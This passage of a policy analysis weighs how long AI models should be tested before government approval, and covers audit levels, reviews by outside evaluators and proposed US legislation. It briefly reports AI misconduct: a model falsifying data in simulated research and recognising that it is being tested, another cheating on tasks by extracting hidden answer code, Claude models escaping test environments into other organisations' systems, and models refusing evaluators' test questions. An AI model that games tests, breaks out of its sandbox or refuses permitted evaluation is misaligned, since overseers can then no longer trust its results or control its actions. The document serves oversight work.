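After t weeks of testing, the flaws not yet found would cause 20 × e^(−t/4) units of harm, and further testing reduces that harm at a rate of 5 × e^(−t/4) units a week. Testing is worth continuing as long as this rate is above 1, the harm caused by a week's delay. The two are equal when t = 4 × ln 5, or about 6.4 weeks. By then the testers have found 80 percent of serious flaws, and the total harm from delay and remaining flaws is 10.4 units, compared with 20 if the model is approved on the first day.

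Suppose the agency can use the model in a restricted way during testing, perhaps in one office with a caseworker deciding every claim, and that this yields half the benefit with negligible harm. Each week of waiting then forgoes only half a unit of benefit. Testing remains worthwhile until t = 4 × ln 10, or about 9.2 weeks, and the total loss falls to 6.6 units. Restricted early use therefore justifies a longer test. If the restrictions fail, for instance because caseworkers start approving whatever the model recommends, the harm is no longer negligible and this advantage shrinks or disappears.

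The best length of testing depends on how bad the flaw could be:

| Cost of the flaw, in units | Weeks of testing if nobody uses the model meanwhile | Weeks of testing with restricted use |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | 0 | 2.8 |
| 400 | 6.4 | 9.2 |
| 4,000 | 15.6 | 18.4 |
| 40,000 | 24.9 | 27.6 |

The agency should immediately approve a tool that drafts internal emails, because its worst flaw would only be annoying. When a tool is worth testing, a harm ten times larger calls for about nine more weeks of testing, so an official can be quite wrong about the size of the harm and still choose a reasonable test length.

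If forty agencies rely on one approval, the calculation gives the same best length of testing as for a single agency, because a flaw and a week of delay each do forty times as much harm. The best length would increase only if simultaneous failures were worse than the sum of separate ones, perhaps because no agency had spare staff to lend. But better testing becomes forty times as valuable. If extra testers could find flaws twice as fast, the best test would last 4.6 weeks and the total loss for each agency would fall from 10.4 units to 6.6. Sharing an approval is therefore a stronger argument for hiring more testers than for longer testing.

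The formula also assumes that testers would eventually find every flaw. If half the serious flaws show up only in real use, testing is worth the delay for just 3.7 weeks. The agency would then need another way to catch the rest, such as checking a sample of finished cases.

### How long do outside testers get?

Outside testers usually get much less than 6.4 weeks. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the published figures with the help of an AI model and spot-checked them. The table shows some of them, along with OpenAI's own figure for Astra:

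| Model and release date | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |

METR and Apollo Research test models for dangerous abilities and behavior, and SecureBio works on biological risks. Developers often don't publish how long testers had, so these cases may not be typical. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also found that outsiders rarely get access more than a few weeks before launch.

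All these periods are shorter than the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed. They can still find obvious problems, as the six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 showed.

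Testers have been fairly open about what they couldn't finish. Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long. In Apollo's simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At the two highest effort settings, however, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41 and 51 percent of samples. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates weren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. The UK institute couldn't complete its tests of how well people can monitor Astra when it works as an agent.

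More testing time wouldn't solve every problem. METR (2026) tried to estimate how long a software task must take a person before GPT-5.6 Sol fails at it half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. Repeating the same tasks for another month wouldn't have settled which figure to use.

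### How often do new models arrive?

Seven large developers released 8 flagship models between March and December 2023, 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 in the first half of 2026, according to *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026). In that last period, each developer released a flagship model about every eight weeks on average.

If the benefits agency tested each of its provider's flagship models for 6.4 weeks, it would have the newest one for less than two weeks before the next came out. It could reasonably skip some releases, particularly if the old model is nearly as good. In the calculation above, the agency lost 1 unit for each week it waited, but an agency loses only the difference between the new model and the one it already has. If that difference is 0.2 units a week, testing is worthwhile for up to almost 13 weeks, by which time the provider would probably have released another model.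 Skipping is less attractive if the new model fixes a dangerous weakness in the old one, or if the provider is about to retire the old one.

### Testing time and waiting time

Testers can also spend much of a short access period waiting. Axios reported that researchers often share one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits. If such limits halved testers' speed in the invented example, the best test length would rise from 6.4 weeks to 7.3, and the total cost from 10.4 units to 15.3. Safeguards can also interfere with testing. Several independent organizations couldn't fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because it refused some test questions or passed them to a weaker model, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

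Approval offices have queues of their own, as FedRAMP's old backlog showed. Suppose the benefits agency's request waits four weeks before anybody opens it, and testing then takes 6.4 weeks. The total cost is 14.4 units. The agency's managers want the model four weeks sooner, and there are two ways to do it:

| Change | Weeks until approval | Expected harm left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the queue | 6.4 | 4.0 | 10.4 |
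| Keep the queue and cut testing to 2.4 weeks | 6.4 | 10.9 | 17.3 |

An agency could announce a four-week saving whether it removed a queue or cut testing. Only cutting the testing reduces assurance, and it leaves the agency worse off than before.

Testers can also do more of their work before a launch date is near. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which METR assessed from mid-February to mid-March 2026. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, wants outsiders to test models during training, because a badly behaved model could do harm before its release. But Charnock and colleagues note that a model can change significantly in the last few weeks before release, so somebody still has to check that the early results apply to the released version.

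Outside testers can't insist on any of this while developers can choose whether to give them access. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testers have to stay on the developers' "good side". The government could at least pay for more testers. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and wants Congress to raise it to at least $100 million a year.

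## What would a reliable fast track require?

A fast track can safely reuse evidence about things that change slowly, as long as somebody retests whatever changes quickly. A developer's procedures for protecting data or handling incidents may stay much the same for a year, while its flagship model changes about every eight weeks. The benefits agency could accept last year's audit of the procedures and spend its own time testing the new model. This works only if officials know what an approval covers and when it lapses, and can act when they learn of a problem.

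### Scope, expiry and change tests

An approval should name the exact model version, its safeguards, the service it runs on and the task. Otherwise evidence about GPT-5.5 can be used to support GPT-5.6 without anyone deciding that it applies. *Certified Safe* proposes that a regulator issue a "deployment card" with the conditions under which a developer may legally deploy a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically once an assumption no longer holds. To detect an unannounced model change, auditors could compare a statistical signature of the model they tested with that of the model customers get. Naming a version is easy, but a provider will probably charge for being held to it, because it has to keep the old version running or give notice before replacing it.

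An expiry date protects against approvals that last longer than their evidence justifies, as happened with cancer drugs that stayed on sale for years after their trials should have finished. OMB already limits temporary cloud authorizations to twelve months. A developer may release six flagship models in that time, so three months seems more sensible for a model, even if the cloud service keeps the twelve-month limit. Expiry dates require staff time for renewals and sometimes interrupt use when nothing was wrong.

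Deadlines for reviewers can make a fast track less reliable. *Certified Safe* recounts that after a poisonous liquid medicine killed more than 100 Americans in 1937, Congress required companies to submit evidence that new drugs were safe, but allowed a drug to be sold unless the FDA rejected it within 60 days. Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. If a fast track has a 30-day deadline, its rules should specify that an unfinished review leads to a restricted approval or none.

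When a model changes, a change test can replace a full assessment only if someone set the pass mark beforehand, as in the FDA's change control plans. The fast track also needs triggers for a new full assessment. Reasonable triggers would be new tools, access to new kinds of data, a new task, a serious incident or a failed change test. An agency can check whether any of these has happened, whereas FedRAMP's categories depend largely on the provider's own judgment. These triggers will sometimes force a full assessment after a harmless change, which could delay the agency by several weeks.

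Some auditors already sell regular retesting. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from the AI Underwriting Company and the AICPA, a professional body for accountants. It combines a SOC 2 security audit with technical tests of AI agents, and the auditors repeat the tests every quarter. Even quarterly tests could miss a whole model generation if it is released and replaced between them.

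### Limits on provisional use

Capping the number of users during provisional approval protects applicants and leaves reviewers able to refuse full approval, which was barely possible with GCC High. If the benefits agency tries a model in one office, it can end the trial and return to the old process over a weekend.

OMB's exemption for pilots already requires limits on scale and duration. Under such limits, most offices go without the model for longer, and the trial office has to keep enough caseworkers to decide every claim. Officials also have to enforce the limits, which is harder when the trial is popular.

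### Who chooses the assessor?

To avoid the conflict of interest that FedRAMP's paid assessors have, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard contract terms so that developers can't shop for a friendly auditor, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. For its more demanding audits, someone other than the developer would have to pay.

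Who chooses the assessor and who pays for the assessment are separate problems. A government office could assign the assessor and still bill the developer, as long as the developer couldn't refuse to pay after an unfavorable report. The office would need staff to run the system, and developers would lose some say over who sees their secrets.

The Federation of American Scientists' proposal to use government-funded research centers would avoid most of this conflict. The "trusted partners" in Executive Order 14409 may find flaws too, but they are less suitable assessors because they are also customers who want to keep their early access.

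### Incident reports and withdrawal

Agencies had GPT-5.6 for eleven days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Such incidents are not rare. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organizations' systems without authorization. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House's AI task force told developers in October to report incidents. Reports to the White House help a benefits official only if someone passes them on.

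A useful report would name the model version, describe what happened, and reach every official who had approved that version. Early reports can help attackers before the developer has a fix, and they embarrass the companies that are most honest. Sending reports to officials in confidence and publishing them later would reduce both problems, though the public would have to wait to learn what happened.

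An official with the power to withdraw an approval also needs a fallback, as the Pentagon's slow move away from Anthropic's models showed. The benefits agency would need an older model, a second vendor or enough people who can still decide claims by hand, and it would have to rehearse the switch. This is probably the most expensive condition for an agency, because it must pay for capacity it hopes not to use. Partial withdrawal is cheaper. For example, the agency could first cut off the model's access to applicants' files but keep using it to draft letters.

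### What can each level of audit rule out?

*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels differ mainly in what the auditors can see and how far they have to trust the developer.

| Level | What the auditors get | What they can detect | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; they can query several versions, switch some safeguards off and read some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safety measures | Abilities that only skilled prompting brings out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
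| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to the model's internals, test logs, past incidents and staff | Careless practice; cherry-picked results; policies that staff don't follow | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
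| AAL-4, very high | Continuous access for several independent teams, with surprise inspections and checks on the computer hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The authors stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, they thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if developers and others invested heavily.

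An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat some of the developer's own tests and check whether staff followed the rules for releasing the model. This work provides much better evidence, but the developer may have released another model by the time the auditor finishes.

This delay matters less if officials separate findings about the developer from findings about a particular model. A finding that staff regularly skip a release check is still useful when the next model arrives, whereas a measurement of the old model's hacking ability may be worthless. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore suggests periodic deep reviews of governance, extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents, and constant automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. This arrangement seems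 better suited to a fast track than the others proposed so far.

Sharing also makes audits affordable. If forty agencies each commissioned an AAL-1 audit of the same model, they would spend $12 million to $24 million in total. One shared audit would cost each agency $7,500 to $15,000. The benefits agency would still need its own test of whether the model handles shared tenancies correctly, because none of the four audit levels covers that.

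### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. It based this partly on the claim that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the new ones. But Anthropic also lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale", in which case experience with smaller models would be a poor guide.

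Anthropic had reused evidence more directly a year earlier. It argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A stated scope is better than an open-ended claim because outsiders can argue about whether a new model falls inside it.

On October 20, METR published its review of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. But their main reason was that the models had limited abilities, which may not be true of the next model. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

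The reviewers could not confidently rule out misalignment. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate" for that purpose and weren't confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk. They described their own review as "relatively lightweight" and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. In that respect, the review fell short even of AAL-1, in which auditors test the model themselves.

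Private access was still useful to Jurkovic and colleagues, because examples left out of the public report led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A bank or agency that had read only the public report would have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR changed no conclusions during Anthropic's check. A veto is still a problem for people who rely on such reviews, because they wouldn't normally learn about a review that a developer had blocked.

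The terms have since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team was getting "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its results. METR saw extensive private data for a second review, which covered the risk that AI could speed up AI research. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the missing material mattered. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two reviews cover different risks, so comparing them can't show how much the extra access helped.

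SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR's willingness to criticize Anthropic publicly suggests that the ties haven't silenced it. But Gyges is right about METR's limited authority, since METR can publish a warning but can't stop a release, and Anthropic could end the arrangement.

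### How RAND and *Certified Safe* would organize approval

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), from the research organization RAND, studies seven US systems for enforcing security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It uses them to design three systems for AI developers, and describes a fourth option in which developers regulate themselves and cooperate with the government on matters such as sharing intelligence. *Certified Safe* goes further than any of these, because its regulator would also judge the model itself.

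| Proposal | Who takes part | How somebody checks | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND: government standards | All developers of high-risk models | Audits, inspections and government attempts to break in | Suspension of operations |
| RAND: federal authorization | Developers that want to sell to the government | Outside assessor, vulnerability scans | Loss of authorization |
| RAND: industry certification | Volunteers | Outside assessor and an industry committee | Loss of certification |
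| *Certified Safe* | Developers planning to train a model above a computing threshold | Experiments agreed with a regulator | No permission to train or deploy |

RAND's proposed federal authorization is the closest to a fast track. The General Services Administration would run it as an extension of FedRAMP, with three levels of strictness, and OMB could start it through policy guidance and procurement rules. Because the government would authorize the developer, many agencies could reuse one decision, and it might carry over to the developer's next model. It would also fill a gap in FedRAMP, which examines the service agencies use but not the developer's whole operation. But its requirements cover security, so the authorization wouldn't show how well a new model behaves.

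Mitch and colleagues rate this option "medium" on security, likely compliance and burden on industry. They warn that strict requirements could deter developers from taking part. But developers have since offered agencies steep discounts, so the government may have more bargaining power than this warning suggests.

*Certified Safe* proposes that a developer get a regulator's permission before training a model. During training, the two would agree on a list of requirements and an experiment to test each one. The developer would run the experiments once the model was finished. Every model above the threshold would go through this process, so developers would have little chance to reuse an earlier approval. The scheme could still save time, because testers wouldn't have to design all the experiments in the last few weeks before launch.

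*Certified Safe* cites the total of only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010 as evidence that the FAA's process works. That figure makes the process look better than it was, because it leaves out the two 737 MAX crashes, which happened abroad. The paper also concedes that nobody yet knows how to write a complete list of requirements for a frontier model, or how to design reliable experiments for all of them.

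### The White House accord

The Trump administration has so far chosen something close to RAND's fourth option. On September 29, 2026, the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president. The two-page accord calls for companies to have four layers of protection: internal controls on what their models can do, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The accord creates no legal duties, though Mascellino reported that Trump called it morally binding.

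According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards in place and aim to have held a board committee meeting. The auditor has no deadline for finishing any work.

Desai, who runs an audit firm and would profit from stricter rules, points out that the accord also doesn't define what qualifications and independence auditors need, or how they should handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls, or let an auditor examine only the least worrying ones. One signatory could commission the equivalent of AAL-1 and another AAL-3, and both would keep their promise. The reported terms don't cover whether an audit of one model counts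 for the next, or whether customers will see any results.

### Three proposals in Congress

The FRONTIER Act is the furthest along of the stronger measures Congress is considering. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it with four cosponsors on July 23, seven weeks after publishing a longer draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, it would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports. In the earlier draft, CAISI would license the organizations that do the checking, and Congress would authorize $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, according to a summary from Trahan's office. Licensing would help with the problem Desai describes, though a developer that could choose among licensed auditors might still pick the most lenient.

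Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with two rival bills. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, much as *Certified Safe* proposes. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. At the 2026 pace, a leading developer could release nine or ten flagship models in that time.

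It is unclear whether any of the three would let a developer reuse an earlier model's assessment. The draft behind the FRONTIER Act defined both "material modification" and "substantial modification" of a model, apparently to treat small and large changes differently. Evaluators inside a company, as in the SAFE AI Act, would be well placed to judge how much a model had changed. A bill that requires approval for each release most needs a clear rule on reuse, because without one the regulator would either repeat the whole assessment or improvise.

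### Cost, scarce auditors and official discretion

At the rate of early 2026, the seven largest developers would release about 46 flagship models a year. AAL-1 audits of all 46 would cost roughly $14 million to $28 million, and AAL-2 audits at least $46 million. A single audit is a small expense for a leading developer. *Certified Safe* put the cost of training the most capable models at more than $100 million in 2024, so a $600,000 audit would add less than 1 percent to that cost.

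The same audit could be too expensive for small companies that adapt existing models, and Desai warns that costly audits would exclude them. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that these companies have also complained about the government's secret review framework. A size threshold would help them, but a small company's model can still misread payslips, so the agency's own test should apply to developers of any size.

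The shortage of auditors may be harder to solve than the cost. Desai notes that technical evaluators understand how models behave, while traditional auditors know how to examine controls and evidence, and neither group can automatically do the other's work. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests joint teams, an accreditation program and an official body to audit the auditors, all of which would take time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) similarly criticized OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework for including outside audits and a procurement gate without stating their prerequisites. If agencies could buy only audited models before there were enough good auditors, they would have to go without or accept weak audits.

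Finally, officials could abuse a power to withdraw approval by punishing a company they dislike or rewarding one they favor. The June order against Anthropic, which gave no technical details, shows how little explanation a developer may get. Published criteria, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies want for the government's reviews, would limit officials' discretion. So would written reasons and a list of requirements that the developer knows before it finishes training, as in *Certified Safe*. But nobody can list every danger in advance, so officials would still need an emergency power to suspend a model. Each suspension could expire after a couple of weeks unless officials published their reasons, with any sensitive details removed.
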